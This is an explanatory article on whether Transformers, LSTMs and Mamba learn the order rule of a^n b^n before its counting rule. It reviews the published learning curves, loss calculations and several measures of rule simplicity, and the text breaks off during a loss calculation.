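# Do neural sequence models learn the easier of two rules first? Evidence from a^n b^n and related languages

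## What are the two rules, and what would it mean to learn one first?

Neural sequence models, such as the language models behind chatbots, are networks that learn to predict the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols before it. Each network starts with random weights and improves through many small corrections, so we can ask whether it learns simple regularities before complicated ones. Ordinary text makes this hard to answer because nobody can write down all the rules that English follows, so researchers often use made-up languages whose rules they know exactly.

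Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, trained several kinds of network on formal languages, including one that contains only strings like ab, aabb and aaabbb. They reported that a Transformer trained on this language "first learns a set obeying the easier rule" and only afterwards narrows down to the language itself. Judging that claim requires some definitions and a clear idea of what the training curves would look like if it were false.

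### Two rules and their overlap

In formal language theory, a language is a set of strings. Fitch and Friederici (2012) stress in *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory* that meaning plays no part in this, and that a grammar accepts some sequences of symbols and rejects the rest. The language a^n b^n consists of all strings of n a's followed by n b's, where n is at least 1.

A string belongs to a^n b^n if it satisfies two rules. The order rule (R2 in the papers) requires all a's to come before all b's. The counting rule (R1) requires as many a's as b's. The string aab obeys the order rule and breaks the counting rule, while abba does the reverse. Each rule by itself defines a set of strings, and a^n b^n is the intersection of the two sets, so it is a subset of each. A network that ends up producing only a^n b^n strings therefore obeys the order rule however it got there,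 so its final output is not evidence that it learned that rule first.

The wording of the order rule matters for strings with only one kind of symbol. Mészáros and colleagues write that a's precede b's, which leaves it unclear whether aaaa obeys the rule. *Position*, an earlier paper by much the same group (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024), states more clearly that an a never follows a b. On that reading, aaaa and bbbb both obey the rule.

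Splitting the language into these two rules is also a choice. Mészáros and colleagues acknowledge that equivalent definitions may exist. For example, the same strings can be defined as those of even length whose first half is all a's and second half is all b's, which doesn't require comparing two totals. A network may not split the language into the same rules that the researchers did.

### Regular, context-free, context-sensitive

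Formal language theory sorts languages by the memory a machine needs to recognise them. A regular language needs only a finite-state automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. A context-free language may also require a stack, from which the machine can remove only the most recently added item. A context-sensitive language may require a working tape as long as the input. Each class includes the ones before it. The order rule alone gives a regular language, because the automaton only has to remember whether it has seen a b yet. The counting rule alone gives a non-regular language, and a^n b^n is also non-regular, because in both cases the machine must keep track of a number with no upper limit. A stack is enough for a^n b^n, since the machine can add a mark for each a, remove one for each b, and check that the stack is empty at the end. The Dyck language of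 correctly nested brackets is also context-free, and a^n b^n c^n is the textbook example of a context-sensitive language.

The order rule is easier by this measure, but the measure fits the experiment only loosely because it concerns infinite languages. The training set of Mészáros and colleagues stops at length 256, so it contains exactly 128 strings. Any finite set of strings is regular, since an automaton with enough states can store it. Mészáros and colleagues also warn that a language's place in the hierarchy may be unrelated to what is difficult for a neural network. "Easier" has more than one proposed definition for networks.

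### From next symbols to whole strings

A next-token model gives a probability to each possible next symbol. One of the options is an end symbol, EOS, which declares the string finished. To get the probability of a whole string, multiply the probabilities of its symbols, each given everything before it, and then multiply by the probability of stopping there:

p(ab) = p(a) × p(b | a) × p(EOS | ab)

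Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2023) give the general formula in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* and complain that many authors leave out the last factor, the probability of the end symbol (EOS). This factor is essential for a^n b^n because much of the counting rule concerns when a string may end. After aaaabb, the order rule forbids another a, and a model that had learned only this rule might divide its probability between b and EOS in any proportion. The counting rule forbids EOS until two more b's have come, and then requires it.

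A model that fits the training data perfectly is a useful reference point. The data contain each of the 128 strings once, so this model gives aaaabbbb a probability of 1/128, which is the product of the probabilities it gives to each symbol. The first a has probability 1. The next three a's have probabilities 127/128, 126/127 and 125/126, because each one rules out one more string. The switch to b then has probability 1/125, which accounts for nearly all the uncertainty in the string. The remaining three b's and the end symbol each have probability 1.

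The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next symbol, measured in nats. A symbol predicted with certainty has a loss of 0, and one given probability 1/2 has a loss of 0.69 nats. Even a perfect model has a total loss of ln 128, or 4.85 nats, on every string, because n is random and no model can predict the switch. Mészáros and colleagues pad shorter strings with a dummy symbol and count it in the losses they report, which makes those losses very small. Averaged over 257 positions (256 symbols and the end symbol), 4.85 nats is 0.019 per position. This is also the lowest test loss they give for this language, reached by the LSTM, a newer extension of it called the xLSTM, and Mamba, so these networks had apparently reached the lowest possible loss. The Transformer came close, at 0.022.

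The loss depends only on a model's predictions after prefixes that occur in the data. The model also makes a prediction after abba, which no string in a^n b^n begins with, but that prediction doesn't affect the loss.

At each training step, the program computes the loss on a batch of strings and changes every weight in the network slightly in the direction that would reduce that loss. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. In the a^n b^n runs of Mészáros and colleagues, the training set has 128 strings and the batch size is 128, so an epoch is one step. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, so it determines the initial weights and the order of the data. Researchers run the same experiment with several seeds to find out whether a result was luck.

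The three architectures that matter most here differ in how they use earlier symbols. At each position, a Transformer uses attention to compute a weighted mixture of information drawn directly from all earlier positions. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads one symbol at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory, with learned gates that control how much of it each new symbol overwrites. Mamba, a state space model, also keeps a fixed-size state and doesn't use attention; the current symbol determines how the state changes.

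### The 256 strings of length 8

Whole-string probabilities can be used to track the learning of each rule directly. Mészáros and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave, throughout training, to all strings of eight a's and b's followed by the end symbol. Of these 2^8 = 256 strings, nine follow the order rule, one for each possible number of a's from zero to eight. Seventy follow the counting rule, one for each way to place four a's in eight positions. Only aaaabbbb follows both rules.

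| Group | Example | Number of strings | Share under a uniform model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rules | aaaabbbb | 1 | 0.4% |
| Order rule only | aaaaabbb | 8 | 3.1% |
| Counting rule only | abababab | 69 | 27.0% |
| Neither rule | abbbbbba | 178 | 69.5% |

The eight order-only strings include aaaaaaaa and bbbbbbbb. The last column describes a model that has learned nothing and assigns probability 1/3 to each of a, b and the end symbol at every position. Every string of length 8 then has probability (1/3)^9, or 1 in 19,683, and all 256 together have about 1.3% of the model's total probability. The rest goes to shorter and longer strings. Each share in the table is a group's probability divided by the total for length 8. The same calculation can be used to compare groups at any point in training.

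Here, almost eight times as many strings follow the counting rule as the order rule, so a network that drifted at random towards one rule or the other would be more likely to produce a string with equal counts. If networks still learn the order rule first, the number of strings that follow it is not the reason.

### What would count for and against the claim

The claim is that the network first learns the easier rule, then finds the full language among the strings that satisfy it. The first part could be true without the second, since a network might learn the order rule first, lose it while working out the counts, and still eventually learn a^n b^n.

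If the network learns the order rule first, there should be a stretch of training in which the eight order-only strings hold far more than their 3.1% share, the counting-only strings have fallen well below 27%, and aaaabbbb does not yet dominate. The claim would be wrong for this language if the counting-only group grew first, if aaaabbbb rose from 0.4% to nearly everything with no stage in between, or if the rule learned first varied from seed to seed. "Easier" also needs a measure that does not depend on the outcome, because if it just means whichever rule the network learns first, no experiment could refute the claim.

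The order-only total can also mislead, because it can be high for a model that has learned only that symbols tend to repeat. Suppose a model starts with a or b at even odds, copies the previous symbol 90% of the time, and is equally likely to stop after any string of length 8. It has no order rule, since it gives bbbbaaaa the same probability as aaaabbbb. Yet the order-only group gets 64% of its length-8 probability, three quarters of that on aaaaaaaa and bbbbbbbb. A real model could plausibly learn to repeat symbols in this way, because repetition is the most obvious feature of the training data. In a string with 64 a's and 64 b's, only one of the 127 neighbouring pairs is a switch. A stricter test would credit a model with the order rule only if the probability of an a directly after a b is well below the probability of a b directly after an a.

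The narrowing can be measured by aaaabbbb's share of the total probability of the nine strings that obey the order rule. Under a uniform model, this share is one ninth, or 11%. If the network finds the language inside the order rule's set, the nine strings should first gain most of the probability, with aaaabbbb not favoured over the other eight. Its share should then rise towards 100% while the total for the nine stays high. The claim would be weakened if that total fell during the rise and strings like bbbbaaaa became likely again. It would also be weakened if aaaabbbb pulled ahead of the other eight from the start, which would suggest that the network was learning both rules together. Every successful network ends training with its probability on aaaabbbb, so telling these accounts apart requires measurements during training.

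Researchers who test animals on a^n b^n face the same problem. An animal that accepts aabb and rejects abab may know only the order rule. To find out, the experimenter has to present strings such as aaabb, which have the right order but unequal counts. Abe and Watanabe reported that Bengalese finches had learned the language, but Fitch and Friederici point out that the study apparently never included such strings, so the birds may have learned only the order rule. The eight order-only strings provide the same test for a network.

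Fitch and Friederici also repeat a warning from a study of zebra finches by van Heijningen and colleagues. Results pooled over several birds can look like mastery of the full language even when each bird follows its own simpler rule. Averaging over seeds carries a similar risk. If half the runs learned the order rule first and the other half learned the counting rule first, average accuracy on the two rules would rise together, even though this happened in no single run.

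## What did the original experiment find?

The claim is based on learning curves in a paper by Mészáros and colleagues that is mainly about how trained networks complete rule-breaking prompts. They had proposed a theory in which an ideal learner favours short explanations over long ones, and they tracked a Transformer's training on a^n b^n to see whether it did the same. The main text has one figure on this, and an appendix has two more, for an LSTM and for Mamba. They presented the work as a spotlight poster at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, in December 2024.

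### How the runs worked

Each batch holds the entire training set of 128 strings, so the order of the data makes no difference. The seed still affects training through the initial weights and dropout, which switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each update (10% in the Transformer, 40% in the LSTM) to keep the network from depending too heavily on any one of them. The optimiser was AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight and shrinks all the weights slightly at every step.

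The networks are tiny. The Transformer has seven layers with five attention heads each, and it represents each symbol with ten numbers, so each head works with two. The LSTM has five layers with 64 memory units each. Mamba has ten layers and represents each symbol with 32 numbers. Going by these dimensions, the Transformer and the LSTM have roughly 150,000 weights each. Only about 3,000 of the Transformer's weights belong to attention, the only part of the network that can move information between positions, so any comparison of b's with earlier a's depends on it.

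It is a little unclear how long training lasted. Mészáros and colleagues list 50,000 epochs among their settings but describe epoch 9,700 as nearly the end of the Transformer's run. Early stopping, which they mention elsewhere, probably explains the difference, since it ends a run once the model stops improving.

Every 100 epochs, they computed how much of the total probability for length 8 each of the four groups received. For the Transformer, they also plotted the log probability of each string at epochs 0, 600 and 9,700. Each epoch had only one update, so the curves could miss a stage that lasted fewer than 100 updates.

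### What happened in each run

| | Transformer | LSTM | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 63656 | 8556 | 91686 |
| Before training | Roughly equal probability for every string | Low probability for strings that obey either rule | Order-rule strings already have the largest probability |
| During training | Order-rule strings gain | Order-rule strings gain, and aaaabbbb soon overtakes them | aaaabbbb leads consistently only after about 3,000 epochs |
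| End of training | aaaabbbb dominates | aaaabbbb dominates | aaaabbbb dominates |

The Transformer's run fits the claim well. The counting-only group started far ahead of the order-only group because it has many more members, but it was the order-rule strings that gained. The description of the run mentions no stage in which the counting-only strings gained.

The LSTM went through the same stages faster. Its starting probability for strings that obey either rule was unsurprisingly low, because most strings of length 8 obey neither. The probability of the order-rule strings rose first, but aaaabbbb soon dominated. With one measurement per 100 updates, this middle stage may consist of only a few points, so it is weaker evidence than the Transformer's middle stage.

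Before any training, Mamba's probabilities already favoured strings that obey the order rule, so it shouldn't count as a third case of a model learning that rule first. This preference must come from the architecture or from the random weights that seed 91686 produced.

Random weights could do this by chance. Suppose an untrained network ignores everything it has read and always prefers a to b by 19 to 1. It gives 70% of its length-8 probability to the order-only group, nearly all of it to the single string aaaaaaaa, and less than 0.1% to the counting-only group. A plot of the four totals would make this network look as though it had learned the order rule, when it only has an accidental preference for one symbol. It is unknown whether this happened with Mamba, but checking its individual string probabilities at epoch 0 would settle the question. Training further seeds would show whether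 untrained Mamba networks usually favour order-rule strings. If they do, that would be an interesting inductive bias, but not something the network learned.

The Mamba run can't show that the model learned the order rule first, because that would require the order-only group to start with no advantage and rise during training. The string aaaabbbb reportedly led "consistently" only after 3,000 epochs, which also suggests that it had taken the lead earlier and lost it. That would be a messier process than narrowing down from a larger set. Two runs still support the claim, though one does so only briefly.

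### One run per architecture

Mészáros and colleagues give no reason for choosing these three seeds. They report 334 runs on a^n b^n over the whole project, and their accuracy tables average over five seeds, but each training curve comes from one run. The plotted runs may be typical, or they may be the ones in which the stages were easiest to see.

Two runs are weak evidence of how common the pattern is. If only half of all runs learned the order rule first, two runs chosen at random would both show it a quarter of the time. Twenty runs out of twenty would be far more convincing, because the chance of that would be less than 5% if the true rate were below 86%.

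There is good reason to expect runs to differ. When the five Transformers completed prompts that broke the order rule, their accuracy on the counting rule had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, even though all five followed both rules perfectly on ordinary prompts. Reizinger and colleagues had averaged over 20 seeds in their earlier experiment on such completions. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes 79 Transformers that learned to turn English statements into yes/no questions. All 79 reached perfect accuracy on questions like those in training, but on new kinds of sentence they split into two clusters that followed different rules. That result concerns the end of training, but if similar networks can finish with different rules, they could also learn rules in different orders.

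The computing requirements are modest. The models were small enough for a consumer graphics card, and the 334 runs took 301 hours of card time, or about 54 minutes each. At that rate, 20 seeds for each of the three architectures would take about 54 hours.

### One string length, already in the training set

The curves cover only strings of length 8, so they show the final stage only for n = 4. A network could learn to stop after the fourth b in aaaabbbb while still guessing where to stop in a string with 100 a's. The Mamba figure of 3,000 epochs is therefore when that network settled on aaaabbbb, not necessarily when it learned the language.

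Dividing by the total for length 8 also hides how much probability the model gives to strings of that length. Since aaaabbbb is only one of 128 equally common training strings, the curves describe less than 1% of the model's output at the end of training. In the middle of training, the network may have given strings this short even less probability, since the typical training string is much longer. A group's curve could then be high even though the model rarely produced any string in that group.

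Measuring longer strings is feasible because the number that obey the order rule grows by only one with each added symbol, while the total number of strings doubles. Only 201 strings of length 200 obey the order rule, so a researcher could compute the probability of each one and estimate the rest by sampling from the model.

Memorisation could also explain the final rise of aaaabbbb, because that string is in the training data. A network with 150,000 weights might learn when to stop for each of 128 values of n separately, without any general method for comparing counts. Researchers could test this by leaving n = 4 and several other values out of training, then plotting the same curves for the missing lengths. If the order-only strings rose first and aaaabbbb later replaced them, the last stage would be much better evidence that the network had learned the counting rule.

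### Five languages without curves

Mészáros and colleagues trained networks on six languages but published learning curves for only this one, and some of the others would test the claim better. One of them consists of nested round and square brackets. Its first rule requires the square brackets to match and nest correctly, and its second requires the same of the round ones. Neither rule is easier, so if simplicity determines the order of learning, neither should come first consistently across seeds. If one did, that would suggest some other cause.

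Another language, b^n a^2m, consists of strings with some b's followed by an even number of a's. Its order rule is much like the one in a^n b^n, but its other rule is about whether a count is even. The trained Transformers did badly on this language, and on ordinary prompts their completions obeyed the order rule only 18% of the time on average. Learning curves would show whether these networks ever learned the order rule and whether they later lost it. Without those curves, it is hard to know if the learning sequence seen with a^n b^n reflects how Transformers learn order rules in general.

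The language a^n b^n c^n would be a natural next step, because its counting rule requires equal numbers of three letters. A network might learn the order of the letters first and then match all three counts at once, or it might match the a's and b's before it matches the c's.

### Does the network find the language inside a larger set?

The second half of the claim is that the Transformer learns the strings that follow the order rule and then picks out a^n b^n as a subset of them. a^n b^n is a subset of those strings by definition, but the claim also means that the network keeps what it learned about order and adds counting to it, which group totals can't establish.

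Suppose the eight order-only strings together hold 80% of the length-8 probability at some point in training. That total could arise in different ways. If each string holds 10%, the network has learned something like the order rule, with no preference about counts. If most of the 80% is on aaaaaaaa and bbbbbbbb, the network may only have learned to repeat symbols, which even a bigram model (one that sees only the preceding symbol) can do. If most of it is on aaaaabbb and aaabbbbb, where the counts are nearly equal, the network is already counting roughly and has been learning both rules at the same time.

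The Transformer's snapshot shows the individual probabilities, but only as colours and only at epoch 600 of a single run. Publishing them as numbers at every measured epoch would answer most of these questions. Readers can also calculate aaaabbbb's share within the order-rule set from the plotted totals, but Mészáros and colleagues do not report that share or discuss when it begins to rise.

Even complete probabilities would describe only the network's output, so they couldn't show whether it learned the full language by building on the order rule. A network that did so might learn early to suppress a after any b, keep that mechanism, and later add another that determines when to stop. A different network could produce identical curves but replace its early mechanism with one that computes the whole continuation from the position of the first b.

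To tell them apart, researchers have to look at the network's internal activations at several points in training. They can use a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a particular fact from the activations. At epoch 600, a probe might detect whether a b has occurred but not how many b's are still missing. Researchers would need to compare it with the same probe on the untrained network, because even random attention weights average over earlier symbols, and that average carries some information about how many were a's. A well-known weakness of probes is that they can detect information the network never uses.

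Interventions are more direct. A researcher could find the components that suppress a after b at epoch 600 and disable them in the finished network. If the network then produced strings with a's after b's but still balanced the counts, the early mechanism would still be enforcing the order in the finished network. If the order remained intact, a different mechanism must now be enforcing it.

*Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (2026) makes this finer kind of measurement on a toy language of numbers and plus signs, in which the symbol after every plus sign must be the most recent even number. The loss fell steeply in the first 2,000 of 20,000 training steps, but the error rate on the rule stayed near 90%, the chance level, for about 7,500 steps. During that time the model was learning how common each symbol was and how to tell plus signs from numbers. The study also explains how the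 trained model carries out the rule. Nobody has published a comparable analysis of the a^n b^n Transformer at epoch 600, so we don't know whether its later counting builds on what it learned earlier about order.

### Replications and later work

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published replication of these three learning curves, by other researchers or by the original group with more seeds. Mészáros and colleagues have released their code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, and they say their experimental logs are also public. Before training new models, someone could check whether the logs contain enough data to plot other runs. An undated proposal, *Solomonoff-like rule extrapolation in a simple programmin language*, describes a way to test the group's theory by sampling short programs that complete a^n b^n strings. It has no results yet and concerns completions, not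 the order of learning.

The closest later finding comes from *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026), which followed models as they learned an artificial grammar built from four categories of word, M, N, P and Q. Early in training, the models systematically predicted sequences they had never seen, as if they had learned a general pattern without its restrictions. This also happened when the researchers put the categories in six different orders, so it did not depend on which category came first. This behavior resembles a network accepting aaaaabbb before it learns to require equal counts. The study supports the general idea that models learn a broad pattern first and narrow it later, but it does not test the a^n b^n result because its grammar has no counting rule.

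Others have studied the order of learning in richer grammars. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) examines how language models learn context-free grammars and the smaller grammars contained in them. In *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026) found that Transformers trained on randomly generated grammars learned dense ones one level at a time, with a plateau between levels, but learned sparse ones all at once.

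## In what sense is the order rule easier?

Mészáros and colleagues explain the order of learning by the relative simplicity of the rules. To test that explanation, researchers need a measure of simplicity that does not depend on the learning curves, and the field has not settled on one. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists seven definitions from earlier work, including how many parameters a model needs to learn a function and how long the shortest program for it is. Paren expects such measures to agree in most practical cases, except for carefully constructed functions. The two rules of a^n b^n are carefully constructed, and the measures do not all agree about them.

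### Description length

Mészáros and colleagues use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object on a fixed universal computer. They argue that the order rule is "simpler to generate" than either the counting rule or the full language, but they don't write out any programs. The comparison below, which is not from their paper, uses informal programs because nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly.

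| Language | A program that generates its strings |
|---|---|
| Order rule only | Draw n and m at random. Print n a's, then m b's. |
| Counting rule only | Draw n at random. Print n a's and n b's in random order. |
| a^n b^n | Draw n at random. Print n a's, then n b's. |

The program that generates the full language, a^n b^n, is, if anything, the shortest, because it draws one number while the order-only program draws two. A bias toward short programs would therefore give no reason to expect a model to learn the order rule before the full language.

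A next-token model reads part of a string and has to work out what can come next, unlike a program that chooses n at the start. For the order rule, a table with two rows is enough: a, b or the end symbol can follow an a, and only b or the end symbol can follow a b. A predictor for a^n b^n must also compare the number of b's with the number of a's to determine when the string should end. The order rule therefore has the shorter program for prediction. The formal definition in Mészáros and colleagues also concerns predictors, since it requires a program that gives next-symbol probabilities after every prompt. Their argument works better if we read "generate" as "predict".

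It is harder to say how much shorter the order rule's program is. In Python, which has a built-in function for counting symbols, the extra comparison takes about one line. A finite automaton has no such function and would need hundreds of extra states to cover the training strings. Changing the universal computer can change Kolmogorov complexity by a constant, and for programs this short the constant could be larger than the difference between the rules.

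### Chance accuracy and the number of allowed strings

Mészáros and colleagues also measure each rule's complexity by its chance-level accuracy, which is the score of a model that gives every possible next token the same probability. On ordinary prompts, this is 0.356 for the order rule and 0.105 for the counting rule, so by this measure the order rule is about three times easier.

The two figures seem to rest on different assumptions. Applying the definition to the five ordinary prompts (the strings of length 8 that can still become a^n b^n, from aaaabbbb to aaaaaaaa) gives 0.105 for the counting rule if the model chooses among a, b and the end symbol. It gives 0.356 for the order rule only if the padding symbol is a fourth option. With three options, the order rule's chance accuracy is 0.55. The difference in assumptions doesn't affect the ranking, and using three options for both rules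 would widen the gap.

The choice of prompts matters more. All five prompts obey the order rule. A model choosing among three options adds only two symbols on average before it stops, so it has few opportunities to put an a after a b. To satisfy the counting rule, it has to make up an exact difference of up to eight symbols.

Without a prompt, the ranking can reverse, depending on string length. At length 2, the order rule allows three strings and the counting rule two. At length 4, the order rule allows five and the counting rule six. At length 8, the order rule allows only nine and the counting rule 70, so the number of allowed strings predicts the wrong order of learning for the published curves. The counting rule allows no strings of odd length.

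The language b^n a^2m, which combines an order rule with an even-count rule, has the same problem. Judged by the chance accuracies that Mészáros and colleagues report, the even-count rule is easier on ordinary prompts (0.473, versus 0.250 for the order rule), but the order rule is easier on out-of-distribution prompts (0.750, versus 0.500 for the even-count rule). On the out-of-distribution prompts, they score the order rule only on the part that the model adds.

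### Memory and the problem of parity

The order rule needs only one bit of memory. It forbids a b immediately followed by an a, so a machine that stores only the previous symbol can enforce it. The counting rule requires a running difference between the two counts. With up to 128 of each letter, this difference can take 257 values, which needs nine bits. Measured by memory, the order rule is therefore much easier, which is the right prediction for a^n b^n.

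Parity shows why memory is not a reliable guide to difficulty for Transformers. The parity of a string of 0s and 1s is whether its number of 1s is odd or even. A machine can track it with one bit that flips at every 1, so the language of strings with odd parity is regular and needs no more memory than the order rule.

In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to accept or reject strings. The training strings had up to 40 symbols and the test strings up to 500. On parity, Transformers averaged 56% accuracy, barely better than guessing, while LSTMs averaged 90%. On majority, the language of strings with more 1s than 0s, Transformers averaged 97%. Majority is closely related to the counting rule because both require comparing two counts. Parity is regular and majority isn't, so the Transformer results are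 the opposite of what the Chomsky hierarchy would predict.

Those test strings were mostly much longer than the training strings, so perhaps the Transformers had learned parity for short strings and failed to extend it. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, avoided this problem by training and testing on the same range of lengths. They looked for the smallest training set from which a network could learn parity when given only the final answer for each string. For strings of 2 to 10 symbols, a six-layer Transformer needed 549 examples, more than a quarter of the 2,044 possible strings, and a one-layer LSTM needed 21. When the maximum length was 20, the Transformer failed even with the largest training set they tried, while the LSTM needed 64 examples.

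The networks of Mészáros and colleagues fit this pattern. On ordinary prompts from b^n a^2m, the Transformers followed the even-count rule 16% of the time on average, and the LSTMs 100% of the time. Both architectures followed the equal-count rule of a^n b^n perfectly. The even-count rule was apparently harder for these Transformers than the equal-count rule, although it takes only one bit to track instead of nine.

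Earlier work had tried to match neural networks to the hierarchy, most prominently *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* by Delétang and colleagues (2023). Their networks produced output strings instead of accepting or rejecting inputs. Butoi and colleagues report that Transformers were weak on parity in both studies, but that the results conflicted on Even Pairs, a language in which the first and last symbols must match. Transformers struggled with it in the earlier study but did better than the recurrent networks in the later one. The same language can evidently be easy or hard depending on the network's task.

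### Sensitivity to single symbols

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, attribute the difficulty of parity to how much the answer depends on each symbol. The sensitivity of a function at a string is the number of symbols that would each change the answer if flipped. Average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of a given length, n. A function that reports the first symbol has an average sensitivity of 1. For majority, average sensitivity grows in proportion to the square root of n. For parity, it is n, the highest possible value, because flipping any symbol changes the answer. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) therefore calls parity, in a sense, the most sensitive Boolean function.

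High sensitivity is a problem for attention because attention averages over positions, and in a long string one symbol barely moves the average. To compute parity, a Transformer has to amplify that small effect, either with large weights or with layer normalisation, which rescales the network's activations. The amplification makes the network fragile. Hahn and Rofin prove that, for long enough inputs, tiny random changes to the weights of a Transformer that computes parity will on average change its predictions substantially. Weights that compute parity are therefore isolated, and training is unlikely to find them.

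Their experiments support this. They trained Transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. The fragility of the solutions for parity rose steadily with length, while for majority and the first-symbol function it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. When a Transformer did learn parity on strings of 25 bits, its fragility jumped just as the loss fell to zero.

Hahn and Rofin don't analyse the two rules of a^n b^n, but their definition is easy to apply at length 8:

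| Average sensitivity at length 8 | Order rule | Counting rule | a^n b^n | Even number of a's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over all 256 strings | 0.44 | 4.38 | 0.06 | 8 |
| Over the strings the rule allows | 6.2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Average sensitivity over all strings correctly ranks the order rule as easier than the counting rule, by a factor of about ten. But it ranks the full language as easier still, although the Transformer learned it last. The full language's sensitivity is low because it allows only one of the 256 strings of length eight, aaaabbbb, and flipping one symbol of a random string almost never produces that string. Averaging over only the strings each rule allows removes this distortion, but also most of the difference between the two rules. For strings of length n, the order rule's average is then n(n−1)/(n+1), which for large n is nearly as high as the counting rule's n.

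Sensitivity is more useful for distinguishing the counting rule, which requires equal counts, from parity, which requires an even count. Averaged over all strings, the counting rule's sensitivity grows roughly with the square root of n, as majority's does, and the theorem gives no lower bound on fragility for functions of this kind. This is consistent with Transformers that can learn a^n b^n but fail at parity.

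However, Hahn and Rofin's theorem doesn't predict which of two learnable rules should come first. They note that it describes the solutions available to a network, not the course of training. It also concerns very long inputs and networks with a single output that can see the whole string at once, whereas a next-token model sees only the earlier symbols. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) extends the argument to multiplication and computing a median, and finds the same growth in sensitivity, but these limits remain.

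### Program length for a Transformer

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, went back to program length but replaced the universal computer with a language designed around the Transformer. They started from RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a Transformer. A RASP program can change each symbol separately or use an attention-like operation to collect information from other positions. It has no loops or branches because a Transformer has a fixed number of layers. Their version, RASP-L, leaves out operations that a Transformer could represent but would probably not learn, such as arbitrary arithmetic on positions.

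In "What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?", Zhou et al. conjecture that a Transformer will usually handle inputs longer than those in its training data if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length, provided the training data are varied enough to rule out shorter programs that fail on longer inputs. Transformers generalised well on four tasks for which they could write short programs, including sorting and finding the most common symbol. They generalised poorly on three tasks without such programs, including parity and ordinary addition. The natural program for parity loops over the string and flips a bit at each 1, but RASP-L doesn't allow such loops. Another program could count the 1s and check whether the total is odd, but Transformers have no numerically stable way to do this for arbitrarily large totals.

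Program length also seems related to training speed. Zhou and colleagues added position markers to addition problems and asked for the answer's digits in reverse order. The RASP-L program for this version was much shorter than the one for the usual order, and the Transformers learned the task faster. This is the closest evidence here that models learn simpler rules sooner, although it compares two separate tasks, not two rules within the same data.

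Zhou and colleagues did not write programs for the order rule or the counting rule, but rough versions are easy to sketch. The order rule needs one operation, which rules out a if the current symbol is b. The counting rule needs attention to tally the a's and b's so far, and then an operation to compare the two counts. The order rule's program is shorter, but only by a few lines. Finding the most common symbol also relies on comparing counts, and Transformers learned that task well, so RASP-L gives no reason to expect the counting rule to be hard. A small problem is that RASP-L's eight-bit integers stop at 127, so a simple tally would fail on the longest training string, which has 128 a's.

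The main weakness of this measure is that a person has to find the program, and failing to find a short one doesn't prove that none exists. The answer also depends on small details of the architecture. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes Transformers that can repeat the same layers for as many steps as a problem needs. Parity has a simple program for these networks, and they generalised to longer inputs better than the baselines did.

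### Choosing a measure before the experiment

"Easier" therefore has a definite meaning only for a given architecture. Parity, for example, is easy for an LSTM but hard for an ordinary Transformer. The gap between the order rule and the counting rule may also be smaller for an LSTM because, as Butoi and colleagues point out, it can use its memory cell as a set of counters. That would fit the LSTM run on a^n b^n, in which aaaabbbb overtook the order-only strings soon after they rose, but one run is weak evidence. Paren found another difference when training Transformers and multi-layer perceptrons, simpler networks without attention, on parities of hidden subsets of bits. The Transformers were more robust to noisy labels, while the perceptrons benefited more from extra data when learning the more complex parities.

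A rule's difficulty also depends on how the task is represented. Ebrahimi and colleagues also trained Transformers to write out the running parity step by step after reading the string. Then 744 examples were enough for strings of up to 20 symbols, the range in which training on the answer alone had failed. For a^n b^n, we could write each string as a pair of numbers, such as 4,4 for aaaabbbb. The order rule would then hold automatically, and the counting rule would only require the two numbers to match.

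Researchers could still choose a measure before they train anything. They can calculate memory, the number of allowed strings, chance accuracy and average sensitivity from the rules once they have stated the string length, the prompts and the set of strings to average over. For RASP-L, they could publish the programs in advance, ideally written by someone who hasn't seen any learning curves. Kolmogorov complexity is less suitable because nobody can compute it and the differences here are small.

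Paren uses "availability" for how easily a network can extract and use a feature of its input. Inferring availability from the a^n b^n curves would be circular, but researchers could measure it directly by training some networks on strings that obey only the order rule and others on strings that obey only the counting rule. They could then use the number of examples each group needed, the quantity Ebrahimi and colleagues measured for parity, to make a prediction for networks that have to learn both rules together.

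The language b^n a^2m would test these measures better than a^n b^n does. In a^n b^n, the order rule is easier by most of the measures, so we can't tell from the published curves which measure, if any, explains the result. In b^n a^2m, the measures give different results. Both rules need one bit of memory, but the order rule is easier by average sensitivity and RASP-L, while the even-count rule is easier by chance accuracy on ordinary prompts.

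## Is the easier rule simply the one that lowers the loss most?

The Transformer learning curve that Mészáros and colleagues took as evidence of a bias towards simple rules could also arise without one. Gradient descent moves a network's weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest at that moment, so a network tends to learn first whatever would remove most of its errors. If ignoring the order rule raises the loss far more than ignoring the counting rule does, a network would learn order first even with no preference for simple rules.

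We can calculate the size of each signal exactly for a^n b^n because the training set contains each of the 128 strings once. Mészáros and colleagues did not publish this calculation.

### The loss at each stage

The average training string has 130 symbols, made up of 64.5 a's, 64.5 b's and one end symbol. A model that uses only the frequency of each symbol has a loss of ln(130/64.5), or about 0.70 nats, on each letter and ln 130, or about 4.87 nats, on the end symbol. The total is 95.3 nats per string.

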